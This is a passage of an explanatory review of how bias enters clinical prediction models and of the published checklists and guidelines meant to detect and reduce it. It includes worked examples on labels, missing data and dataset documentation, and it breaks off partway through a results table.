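# Checklists for reducing bias in healthcare AI: what they recommend from data to deployment, and whether following them helps patients

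## How does a clinical AI system come to treat some patients worse than others?

A clinical prediction model is software that takes facts about a patient, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, and estimates the chance that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors have used such estimates for decades, mostly as point scores simple enough to add up at the bedside. Electronic health records and greater computing power later allowed developers to fit far more complicated models to far larger groups of patients. These models do not always work equally well for everyone. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference between groups of patients in how well a model works or in what they get from its use.

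A clinical model has to estimate a patient's risk, because risk can't be measured directly like blood pressure. Paulus and Kent (2020) explain in *Predictably unequal* that the estimate comes from how often the outcome occurred among other people with similar features, and that different definitions of "similar" can give the same person very different risks. Most of the problems described below come from who those other people were and what was recorded about them.

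### From an idea to a tool on the ward

*Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) describes how bias can enter at each stage of building and using a model. The first stage is deciding which condition to predict, in which patients, and what clinicians should do with the prediction. Research funding influences this choice, and a disease that gets little research will probably have few models built for it. In the United States, about 40,000 people have cystic fibrosis, which is more common in White patients, and about 100,000 have sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Yet the National Institutes of Health spends over three times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis.

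Next the developers collect data, often records that hospitals or insurers made for other purposes, and pick the label, which is the recorded outcome the model will predict. Then they prepare the data by filling gaps or dropping incomplete records, merging categories, and choosing the variables the model may use. Even a well-established variable can cause problems. Nazer and colleagues point to several studies in which the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure and an obvious choice for a model that screens for sepsis, performed less well for Black patients, women and people with disabilities.

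In training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels in one part of the data. Validation then tests the model on patients whose data were not used in training, ideally from a different hospital. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its own dataset and does badly on other data. Nazer and colleagues cite a review of 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models, which found that only half had used appropriate methods to check for overfitting.

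During deployment, a hospital connects the model to its live records and decides what each score should trigger. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use because of drift, a change over time in patients, clinical practice or how data are recorded that alters how well the model works. For instance, a model that detects skin cancer from photographs might fail in summer, when more patients are tanned than in the photographs used to develop it.

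### Counting the errors

A small example from Paulus and Kent is enough to define the usual measures. Of 100 patients, 20 have a condition, and a model flags some of the 100 as high risk.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom it misses, 4 of 20, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, 16 of 80, or 20%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 16 of 32, or 50%.

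A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. If it gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. A model can be well calibrated across all patients and still underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in another.

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classes correctly, is 80% in this example. It would also be 80% if the model flagged nobody at all. So a single overall figure says little even before anyone asks about groups, and developers who want to know about groups have to fill in the table again for each of them. (Where a condition is commoner in one group than another, an imperfect model cannot equalise all of these measures at once.)

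### An algorithm that predicted cost

Much of the writing on bias in healthcare AI goes back to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm in live use. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, together with the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

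The sample came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. The software prompted a primary care doctor to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

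Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. But the algorithm was built to predict the next year's medical spending, and it did that well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the model looked fair by the usual test of calibration.

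The bias arose because patients' costs did not match their needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the paper's proposed explanations are transport, jobs and childcare, how doctors treat Black patients, and the distrust this treatment has caused. Whatever the combination of causes, a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

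The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure came from a simulation, not a working algorithm, although Nazer and colleagues, for example, repeat it without saying so. The researchers also trained new models on different labels and tested them on a held-out third of the data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. That share is nearly double but still well below 46.5%. One likely reason is that the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict from the previous year's data. Predicting illness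 instead of cost made the model somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients. The top 3% by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the top 3% by predicted cost.

After finishing this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found the same pattern, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

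All of these results come from re-scoring past records. Nobody used the new label to enrol patients, so we cannot tell from the study whether the correction would have led to more care or better health for Black patients. The study also adopts the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. The authors acknowledge that who benefits is a causal question, which predicting illness does not settle.

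The paper did not name the product, but the press soon did. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, reported that Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems choose patients using many kinds of data besides cost. New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent, UnitedHealth Group, on 25 October 2019. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed how well the model predicted cost. The researchers had confirmed this, but they objected to using predicted cost to choose patients.

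### Where the differences come from

Using cost in place of need is an example of label bias, which occurs when a label's meaning, or the way it is recorded, differs between groups. In another example, from Paulus and Kent, a developer wants to direct cancer screening to the places with the most cancer and uses recorded diagnoses as the label. Affluent communities get more screening, so doctors there find more thyroid and breast cancers, and the model then directs still more screening to those communities. Checking the model's performance in each group generally reveals other kinds of bias, but label bias is unusually hard to catch because that check relies on the faulty label.

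A model can also have a sound label but be trained on an unrepresentative sample of patients. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, used the records of more than 700,000 US veterans to build a model that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden and potentially fatal loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* (2021) reports that the model predicted 55.8% of all episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those that went on to require dialysis. About 94% of the veterans were men, so these averages mostly reflect how well the model worked for men. If a model caught 80% of cases in men and only 50% in women, and both sexes fell ill equally often, its overall sensitivity in a population like this one would still be 78%.

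Adding data from an underrepresented group does not always make a model work better for that group. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works, but not without some tweaking* reports that Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 hospital stays of veterans and 165,359 at the university's own hospitals. It performed worse for women than for men in both. Updating it with the university's data, which had a more even balance of men and women, narrowed the gap there but widened it among veterans. The gap also persisted after the researchers matched the women in the two systems on their characteristics. They concluded that having too few women in the data could not fully explain the gap, and suspected that veterans' hospitals care for men and women differently.

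Faulty measurements can also lead a system to treat a group worse, even when the group is well represented in the data. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tends to read too high on darker skin. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with direct tests of arterial blood in hospital patients receiving extra oxygen. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), when the oximeter showed 92 to 96% in one Michigan cohort, the blood test found a level below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients. In a second cohort, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%. A model that uses oximeter readings as an input takes in the same error and may underestimate the risk to these patients.

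Some values are missing from patient records, and seldom at random. Nazer and colleagues note that a clinic may have no weight on file for a patient who uses a wheelchair. The two most common ways to deal with such a gap are to delete the patient from the analysis, which removes disabled people from the data, or to fill in the average weight of everyone else, which may be far from the patient's own. Missing data can also prevent developers from checking for bias. Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, so a developer who relies on those databases cannot compare a model's errors across ethnic groups.

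Finally, bias may enter if clinicians respond unequally to the same output. For example, a doctor might offer a care programme to only one of two patients with the same high score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who joined the care programme were Black. If doctors had enrolled patients at the same rates for each score regardless of race, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance (P = 0.83). So there was no clear sign of unequal response in that hospital. But the doctors also did little to correct the algorithm, which bears on Optum's defence that health systems look at more than cost. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

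### Why a checklist looked like the answer

The mistake of using cost as the label was industry-wide. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. A standard question might prevent such a common mistake if someone asks it while the team is still choosing the label. The other sources of bias also arise in steps that nearly every project goes through, so a developer can ask in advance who is missing from the sample or which instruments read differently on different patients.

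Ordinary testing had not revealed these problems, because average accuracy hides them and many developers did not test even average accuracy thoroughly. According to *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), an earlier review of machine-learning models for kidney injury found that researchers rarely validated the models on outside data or reported their calibration. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026) notes that people who use a biased model often do not know it is biased.

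Better statistics would help with much of this, but not with a bad label. Paulus and Kent argue that recognising a bad label requires outside knowledge of how the data came about. A checklist question can at least prompt a team to find out. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted that researchers had published a few checklists for spotting possible bias, but the field still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use would produce biased results.

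## Which checklists exist, and what kind of instrument is each?

In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) found 46 published ways of evaluating clinical AI, in a search that ran to the end of February 2026. Most were reporting guidelines, which list what a study must disclose, and few were validated tools. Only about a third came from teams that included someone from outside academia.

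The instruments that deal with bias are easiest to tell apart by what their users have to do. Developers may have to answer questions about a model, document a dataset or write up a study in a set format, while hospitals may have to complete a procedure before they start using a tool.

### Questions about one's own model

The shortest instruments are self-assessment lists. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) is one for developers and for healthcare providers who are choosing a model. The user first writes down what the model predicts, how the hospital will use it and which disadvantaged groups are of most concern, then collects the existing evidence on the model, and finally answers 11 questions (the paper's count, though its table seems to contain 12). The questions cover six sources of bias: a poor label, modelling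 choices, unrepresentative training data, unequal measurement, missing validation in subgroups, and clinicians who respond differently to the same output.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Johns Hopkins University, had expertise in machine learning, health services research, health disparities and informatics. They divided a model's life into four phases and identified how bias enters each one by reviewing the literature and talking with people who work in that phase. They then wrote questions about these sources of bias and revised them in working sessions and pilot tests. The user ends up with a level of concern for each source, but no set instruction about what to do next. The team intended the answers to guide later measurement and correction.

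Nazer and colleagues published their checklist in 2023 in a review of how bias arises. They argued that existing tools mostly helped authors and reviewers report and evaluate AI, and did not specifically address biases that lead to health disparities. Their table has 22 questions across six stages, from framing the problem to implementation, with an action plan for each stage. They want research ethics boards and peer reviewers to check the answers. They based the list on their own reading and describe no vote or pilot test. The questions vary widely in how much work they require. Answering "What subgroups make up the population?" requires counting patients, but a developer can answer "Is the data accurate and reliable?" with a simple yes.

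### Documenting a dataset

STANDING Together is an international project, run from Birmingham in England, that focuses on the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for curators, who assemble a dataset and make it available, and 11 are for people who use the data to build, test or monitor an AI tool.

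The project divided the work between the dataset's curator and its user because it is hard to say what bias a dataset will cause until someone has a use in mind. The curator describes who is in the data, who is missing and how the data came about. The user then tests the AI tool in groups at risk of worse health and writes a plan for dealing with any gaps.

The funding was originally for work on bias by race and ethnicity. The team widened the scope after realizing that the relevant attributes vary between countries (caste matters in some, for example) and can combine. They therefore avoided a fixed list of groups and left users to choose and justify their own.

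### Procedures for hospitals

Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) is much longer and gives a hospital steps to follow in order. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) describes 37 procedures for assessing an existing tool and 34 for a new one. An existing tool needs more because the hospital has to check that it suits local patients and working practices. The procedures follow eight decision points, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the tool, and each procedure lists the people and data it requires. They serve five aims: accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency.

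The Health AI Partnership started HEAAL because its interviews with 89 people from US health organisations and their partners had produced no consensus on how best to assess an AI tool's effect on health inequities. Thirteen of the interviewees were specialists in AI ethics and bias. The partnership then held a workshop where 77 people discussed real cases, and six developers with different backgrounds, including a community representative, turned the ideas into procedures.

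Staff at Duke Health tried two drafts on a model that predicts sepsis in children. The first draft grouped the procedures by aim, which led the data scientists to repeat analyses, so its developers put the procedures in chronological order. All the case studies involved models that hospitals had built themselves, whereas most AI in healthcare comes from outside suppliers.

The *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (version 0.3, June 2024) comes from the Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. It also follows a tool from planning to monitoring, but it uses yes/no questions. A "Reporter" gathers evidence for each answer, and a "Reviewer", who may be an executive or an outside assessor, decides whether the evidence meets the criterion. They do this at four checkpoints: after planning, before a small pilot, before full deployment,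 and at intervals afterwards.

In an invented example from the document, emergency admissions have fallen overall but remain higher among Black patients. The Reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks which risk threshold the team chose and why.

### Broad guidelines

Two other documents cover the whole life of a tool in more general terms. One, *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), gives 30 recommendations for trustworthy healthcare AI, mainly for the teams that develop and deploy it. Only three come under fairness: identifying possible sources of bias early, collecting information on patients and data, and evaluating bias and correcting it where necessary. The rest cover topics such as security, usability and explanation.

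Each recommendation has one grade for research prototypes and another for tools meant for clinical use. The grades aren't always consistent. For clinical tools, evaluating bias is "highly recommended", but collecting the patient attributes this requires is only "recommended".

The second document began in 2020, when the US Congress wrote to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to ask whether clinical algorithms contribute to racial bias. AHRQ commissioned an evidence review, then recruited a nine-member panel with the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities (NIMHD) and two other federal offices. The panel heard from experts at a two-day public meeting and from patients and communities at a later one.

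*Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023) lists five principles, which are to promote health equity, make algorithms transparent and explainable, engage patients and communities, identify fairness problems and trade-offs openly, and hold someone accountable. The principles are meant for everyone from developers to regulators, and a hospital that adopted them would still need to write its own procedure.

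### Reporting and grading studies

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced a 2015 version that mainly covered older regression methods. It has 27 main items, or 52 counting their parts, and addresses fairness in several sections. For instance, authors should report performance in key subgroups and describe anything they did to make the model fairer.

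Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and isn't a tool for judging quality. A paper can therefore comply fully even if its model works badly for one group, as long as the paper reports this.

For judging quality, they refer readers to a companion tool, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) have since published as *PROBAST+AI*. Its full name includes "risk of bias", a phrase with an older and different meaning: the chance that flaws in a study have distorted its estimate of how well a model works. But *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a review that used the tool, reports that it also has new criteria on algorithmic bias and on whether the data are representative.

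The tool has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026), another review that applied it, explains that an answer of "no" or "probably no" flags a concern. Reviewers, editors, companies and health bodies can all use the tool.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025; journal issue dated March 2026) updates an earlier scoring system to measure how completely a paper reports the items in TRIPOD+AI.

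| Instrument | Stages covered | Action or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Framing to clinical use | Answers and a level of concern; no set action |
| Nazer and colleagues | Framing to monitoring | Answers, with suggested actions |
| STANDING Together | Mainly data and testing | Disclosure by curators; disclosure, testing and a risk plan by users |
| HEAAL | Choice of problem to retirement | Action |
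| Coalition for Health AI | Planning to monitoring | Action, with evidence for a reviewer |
| FUTURE-AI | Design to monitoring | Action |
| AHRQ/NIMHD principles | Framing to retirement | Action, in general terms |
| TRIPOD+AI | Development and testing, as published | Disclosure only |
| PROBAST+AI | Development and testing, as published | A judgement of the study |

### What a panel's agreement is worth

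STANDING Together, TRIPOD+AI, FUTURE-AI and the coalition's checklist all used some version of the Delphi method, a way of finding out what a group of experts agrees on. The organisers draft a list of candidate items, usually from the literature, and panel members separately rate and comment on each one. The organisers then revise the items, share the results with the panel and ask for another round of ratings. The early rounds are usually anonymous, which makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the rest. Many projects finish with a meeting.

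For STANDING Together, 194 people voted on 30 draft items in the autumn of 2022. In a second round, 106 people voted on the revised wording, and 71 voted on one late addition. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days, considered 32 items and removed three. Alderman and colleagues count more than 350 contributors from 58 countries, including countries where people had only looked at the drafts on the project's website. The Delphi participants came from 25 countries.

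The voting rule can matter as much as the number of voters. In STANDING Together's online rounds, an item stayed unless at least 75% voted to exclude it. In TRIPOD+AI's first round, an item went forward unchanged only if at least 70% called it desirable or essential. An item that 60% of a panel wanted to drop and 40% wanted to keep would survive under the first rule, but under the second the organisers would remove, merge or reword it. STANDING Together's online voters removed no items. All three deletions came at the meeting, where an item needed 70% in favour. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may accept most items in a long survey.

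High agreement shows that experts find an item clear, relevant and acceptable, which is useful because people are unlikely to use a list they find confusing or pointless. But agreement can't show that using the item helps detect bias or improves patients' outcomes. To find that out, researchers have to try the item on real models and follow what happens afterwards.

Agreement also depends on who is on the panel. The 200 participants in the second round for TRIPOD+AI could name more than one field of work. Seventy-eight named statistics or data science, three named patient representation or engagement, and one named ethics. The item on involving patients and the public got 69% agreement, just under the threshold, but was not dropped, because the steering group kept it for discussion at the final meeting. Collins and colleagues also held a separate meeting, not originally planned, with nine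 patient and public representatives.

Some recommendations drop out because they are too specific or too demanding for everyone to accept. Lekadir and colleagues began with 55 recommendations and discarded those that drew considerable negative feedback, particularly ones that prescribed specific methods. They also dropped a proposal for third parties to carry out clinical evaluations, because experts thought it impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. In the final vote, fewer than 5% of the consortium's 117 members disagreed with any recommendation. Such near-unanimity was to be expected, because the text had already been through seven rounds of changes to meet their objections.

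The instruments resemble one another, but they are not independent, so an item that appears in five of them has not necessarily convinced five separate groups. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London co-wrote STANDING Together, TRIPOD+AI and FUTURE-AI. Collins, who led TRIPOD+AI, also co-wrote FUTURE-AI, and Nazer co-wrote STANDING Together. The teams also drew on earlier lists in drafting their own.

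### The argument over tick-boxes

Alderman and colleagues want their recommendations to prompt inquiry "rather than acting as a checklist", and they invite users to write a reflective statement on each item instead of answering yes or no. They argue that every dataset has limitations, so documenting a gap is useful and should not count against a team. Penalizing teams for answering "no" would also give them a reason to answer "yes" when it isn't true.

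Kim and colleagues worry that a hospital could use HEAAL, their own set of procedures, as a "rubber stamp", picking the patients or analyses that make a tool look harmless and then presenting the completed assessment as proof of its commitment to equity. They suggest that hospitals record their assessments in public registries, like those for clinical trials, so that outsiders could see whether a tool was being used as originally planned.

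But people who have to apply these instruments often want firmer instructions. The data scientists who tested HEAAL asked its developers to replace "engage" with "seek approval from" a particular person, and to state what to do with each result. Regulators and others told the STANDING Together team that they found it hard to know where to set the threshold for acceptable practice. Fixed questions also make it easier for outsiders to compare two models or count how many teams skipped a step. Reflective statements can become boilerplate too, and boilerplate takes longer to read than ticked boxes.

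The Coalition for Health AI's form combines the tick-box and open-ended formats by requiring evidence for each yes/no answer and having a second person, the Reviewer, judge it. This looks like the better design because someone who has seen the data can catch a careless "yes". The protection is weaker if the Reviewer works for the organisation that wants to use the tool, which version 0.3 allows, although it describes outside review as the ideal. None of these groups reports trying both formats on the same model, so the case for either still rests on experience and argument.

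## What do they ask for when the problem is framed and the data are gathered?

A model can predict equally well for every group of patients and still make care worse for one of them, depending on how a hospital uses the prediction. *Preventing Bias and Inequities in AI-Enabled Health Tools* (Locke, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Clinics lose money when patients don't show up, so schedulers often book a second patient into the same slot as someone the software flags. In the United States, the software more often flags Black, Latino or Native American patients, who are more likely to lack reliable transport or paid sick leave. If both patients turn up, they have to wait or get a rushed appointment, and may be less likely to come next time. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, decided instead to ask which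 kind of help, such as a reminder call, paid parking or a video visit, would get each patient in its own health system to the appointment.

Comparing the software's accuracy across groups might not have revealed the problem, because the predictions could be right. Locke and colleagues therefore want developers to establish, before they build anything, what causes the problem and for whom, and what staff will do when they see the output. Nazer and colleagues similarly begin their checklist by asking whether the algorithm could have unintended consequences for certain groups.

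Locke and colleagues also suggest predicting who would benefit most from scarce support, instead of who is at highest risk. This is a better question, but it is harder to answer because developers need to know how similar patients fared with and without the support, not just who ended up in hospital, which records already show.

Both papers recommend a mixed team from the start. Nazer and colleagues list clinicians, data scientists, future users and members of underrepresented groups. Locke and colleagues add people who know how the data were produced, and suggest including bioethicists or researchers who study health inequity. They support this with cases like the double-booked clinic, where a receptionist could have told the developers what would happen to a flagged appointment.

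### Testing the label

Developers next decide what the model should predict. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, tells them to write down the "ideal target", meaning what a perfect algorithm would tell the user, before working with any data. According to Locke and colleagues' summary of the later steps, developers then identify what the model is trained to predict and check whether it differs from the ideal target in any group.

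To do this, the developer needs a second measure that is closer to the ideal target than the label. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients with serious kidney disease and trains a model to predict who will be referred to a kidney specialist. The label is referral, and the second measure is a blood test showing severe loss of kidney function. The developer sorts patients into bands by their model score and compares the groups' blood test results within each band. The figures in this example are invented.

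| Predicted chance of referral | Referred, group A | Referred, group B | Severe loss of function, group A | Severe loss of function, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 36% | 54% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for referrals in both groups, but patients in group B who score 30% have severe disease as often as patients in group A who score 50%. If the hospital offers help to everyone who scores 50% or more, patients in group B have to be sicker than those in group A to get it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost-based algorithm by comparing patients this way, using chronic illnesses and test results as their second measures. The developer can then train models on other labels and see which label leaves the smallest difference in illness between groups at the same score.

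The test is only as reliable as the second measure. A count of diagnosed illnesses misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so it will understate how ill a group is if that group has less access to care, and this may hide some of the bias. Blood test results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they are available only for patients someone chose to test. If doctors tested patients in group B only when they looked very unwell, the 36% in the table would be too high.

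### What should come with a dataset

Most developers use data that someone else collected, and can't see its faults unless the curator describes them. STANDING Together first published its items on such descriptions in *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023), and Alderman and colleagues later explained each one. These are the items for curators that bear most directly on bias.

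| What the curator describes | A problem this could reveal |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from, such as routine care, a trial or an app | A trial's entry rules shut out patients whom a hospital will see |
| How the curator selected records and combined sources | Large city hospitals supplied all the records, so rural patients are missing |
| Which groups are present or absent, and why | People with limited mobility couldn't get to the trial clinic |
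| How attributes such as ethnicity were recorded, and any merging of categories | Staff guessed patients' ethnicity, or "other" covers several communities |
| How much is missing, why, and whether this differs between groups | Poorer patients missed scans because they couldn't afford the journey |
| Devices and software used, and where they are less accurate | Oximeters read too high on darker skin |
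| Who chose the labels and how they produced them | The label is a proxy such as cost, or one doctor's opinion |
| Changes over time in patients, care or recording | A new blood test arrived halfway through |

Other items cover funding, consent, permitted uses, the involvement of patients, and any earlier assessment of bias.

The item on attributes asks for the share of patients listed as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". An "other" group that makes up 6% of a dataset might contain three communities of 2% each, and a model could fail badly in one without much effect on the group's average. Broad named categories have the same problem. Nazer and colleagues point out that "Hispanic" combines Mexicans and Puerto Ricans, among others, so one diabetes model for the whole category may not suit everyone in it. Alderman and colleagues advise curators to let patients report their own attributes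 where possible, and to supply the original categories alongside any merged ones.

More detail can also endanger people. In some countries, data on a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. Where there is such a risk, Alderman and colleagues recommend giving only totals for the dataset. But a developer who knows only that 4% of patients are gay can't work out how well a model performs for those patients.

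The second part of the recommendations is for the people who use the data. Before testing a tool, they should name the groups who may be at risk from that particular use, drawing on published evidence, specialists and people with experience of the condition. This makes it harder to report only the groups for whom the model performed well. They should also look for at-risk groups that nobody expected. They should then report which groups the data cover poorly, whether the data's faults affect some groups more than others (including the patients marked "unknown"), and how the dataset's original purpose differs from the tool's.

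It isn't clear how finely a developer should divide the patients. Locke and colleagues accept that no dataset can represent every combination of race, sex, age and illness, and say that more research is needed on which combinations matter. Groups shrink quickly as characteristics are combined. If three characteristics each apply to 10% of patients, independently of one another, only about 10 patients in 10,000 will have all three.

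### Trying the items on real datasets

The STANDING Together team tested the usefulness of its draft items by systematically reviewing datasets for COVID-19, heart failure and mammography. *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* (Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues, 2024) examined 192 datasets. Only 48% gave patients' country of origin and 43% gave their age, while fewer than a quarter included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. Some contained old chest x-rays of children that were not identified as such. If a developer used those x-rays as examples of patients without COVID-19, a model could appear to detect the disease when it had only learned to tell children from adults.

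The other two reviews found similar gaps. *Diversity and inclusion within datasets in heart failure* (Laws, Charalambides and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent reporting of sex, gender and socioeconomic status, and only 20 datasets (28%) were fully accessible. The mammography review covered 254 datasets, of which 33 (13%) reported race or ethnicity, including the one extra dataset added by the *Corrigendum to “Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets”* (2025).

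The items cover information that is usually missing, and reviewers can check for it. The reviews didn't test whether developers who have this information build fairer models. Documentation also takes time, and Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that small teams will struggle to find it. A developer using an old dataset may be unable to find out how the original staff recorded ethnicity. In that case, the recommendation is to report the gap.

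### Missing values

After gathering the data, the developer has to deal with missing values, usually by deleting records or filling in averages. In an invented dataset of 1,000 patients, 100 use wheelchairs. Ordinary scales don't suit wheelchair users, so their weights are missing more often.

| | Wheelchair users | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Weight on file | 40 | 855 |
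| Average recorded weight | 65 kg | 80 kg |

If the developer deletes everyone without a recorded weight, 895 patients remain and only 40 of them use wheelchairs. Their share falls from 10% to 4.5%, although the developer never set out to exclude them. The model has less than half as many wheelchair users to learn from, and the test data shrink in the same way, so poor results in this group are harder to notice. The hospital will still have to use the model on patients with no recorded weight.

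Filling in missing weights with the average keeps every patient in the data but distorts the weights of wheelchair users. The average of the 895 recorded weights is about 79 kg, so the developer enters 79 kg for 60 wheelchair users. If they really weigh about 65 kg, like the wheelchair users who were weighed, the entered weights are about 14 kg too high on average. For the other patients with missing weights, the average error is less than 1 kg. A model that uses weight to predict a drug's side effects would therefore have good information about most patients but poor information about wheelchair users.

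Deleting extreme values can do similar damage. Nazer and colleagues note that very low weights are more common in people who have lost a limb or are terminally ill, so a developer who deletes these values as typing errors removes real patients from the data.

Their checklist doesn't help much here, because it recommends "imputations" (filling in missing values) without saying which kind, and using averages is one kind. Elsewhere in the paper they name a better method, multiple imputation. The developer uses what is known about each patient to generate several plausible values for each gap, fits the model to each completed dataset, and combines the results, which preserves the uncertainty about the missing values. In the example, a method that took wheelchair use into account would fill the gaps with values around 65 kg.

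This still assumes that the 60 unweighed wheelchair users resemble the 40 who were weighed. If staff weighed only those who could stand for a moment, that assumption may be wrong, and no calculation on the existing data can show whether it is. The STANDING Together item therefore recommends reporting the causes of missing data as well as the amount. Alderman and colleagues also want curators to keep the original values, including the gaps, so that later developers can choose another method.

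### Does work on the data shrink the gaps?

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested two steps that the checklists recommend: choosing a better label and collecting data from the right groups. They used their own measure, AEquity, which estimates how much data a program needs to learn the patterns in a group.

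To calculate this measure, the researchers train an autoencoder, a program that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it, on a small sample of the data. They repeat this with different sample sizes to see how quickly the errors fall. This gives an estimated sample size on a scale where each extra point means a doubling. If two groups with the same label get very different values, the label may mean different things in each. Comparing each group's value with the value for both groups combined then suggests whether to collect data equally from both or mostly from one.

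The first dataset was the insurance claims example from Obermeyer and colleagues. In a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, the values for high-risk patients differed by 0.47 between the two groups when the label was total cost, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The measure therefore identified the better label with 3% of the data, but this was a known case and the candidate labels were already available.

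The second test used chest x-rays and nine possible findings. The researchers calculated AEquity on 1,024 patients, then used it to decide which further images to add, up to 30,000. They judged the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the finding than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Gulamali and colleagues report that the gap between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding, although the AUCs themselves are less impressive.

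| Finding | White patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, before | Black patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Filled air spaces (consolidation) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

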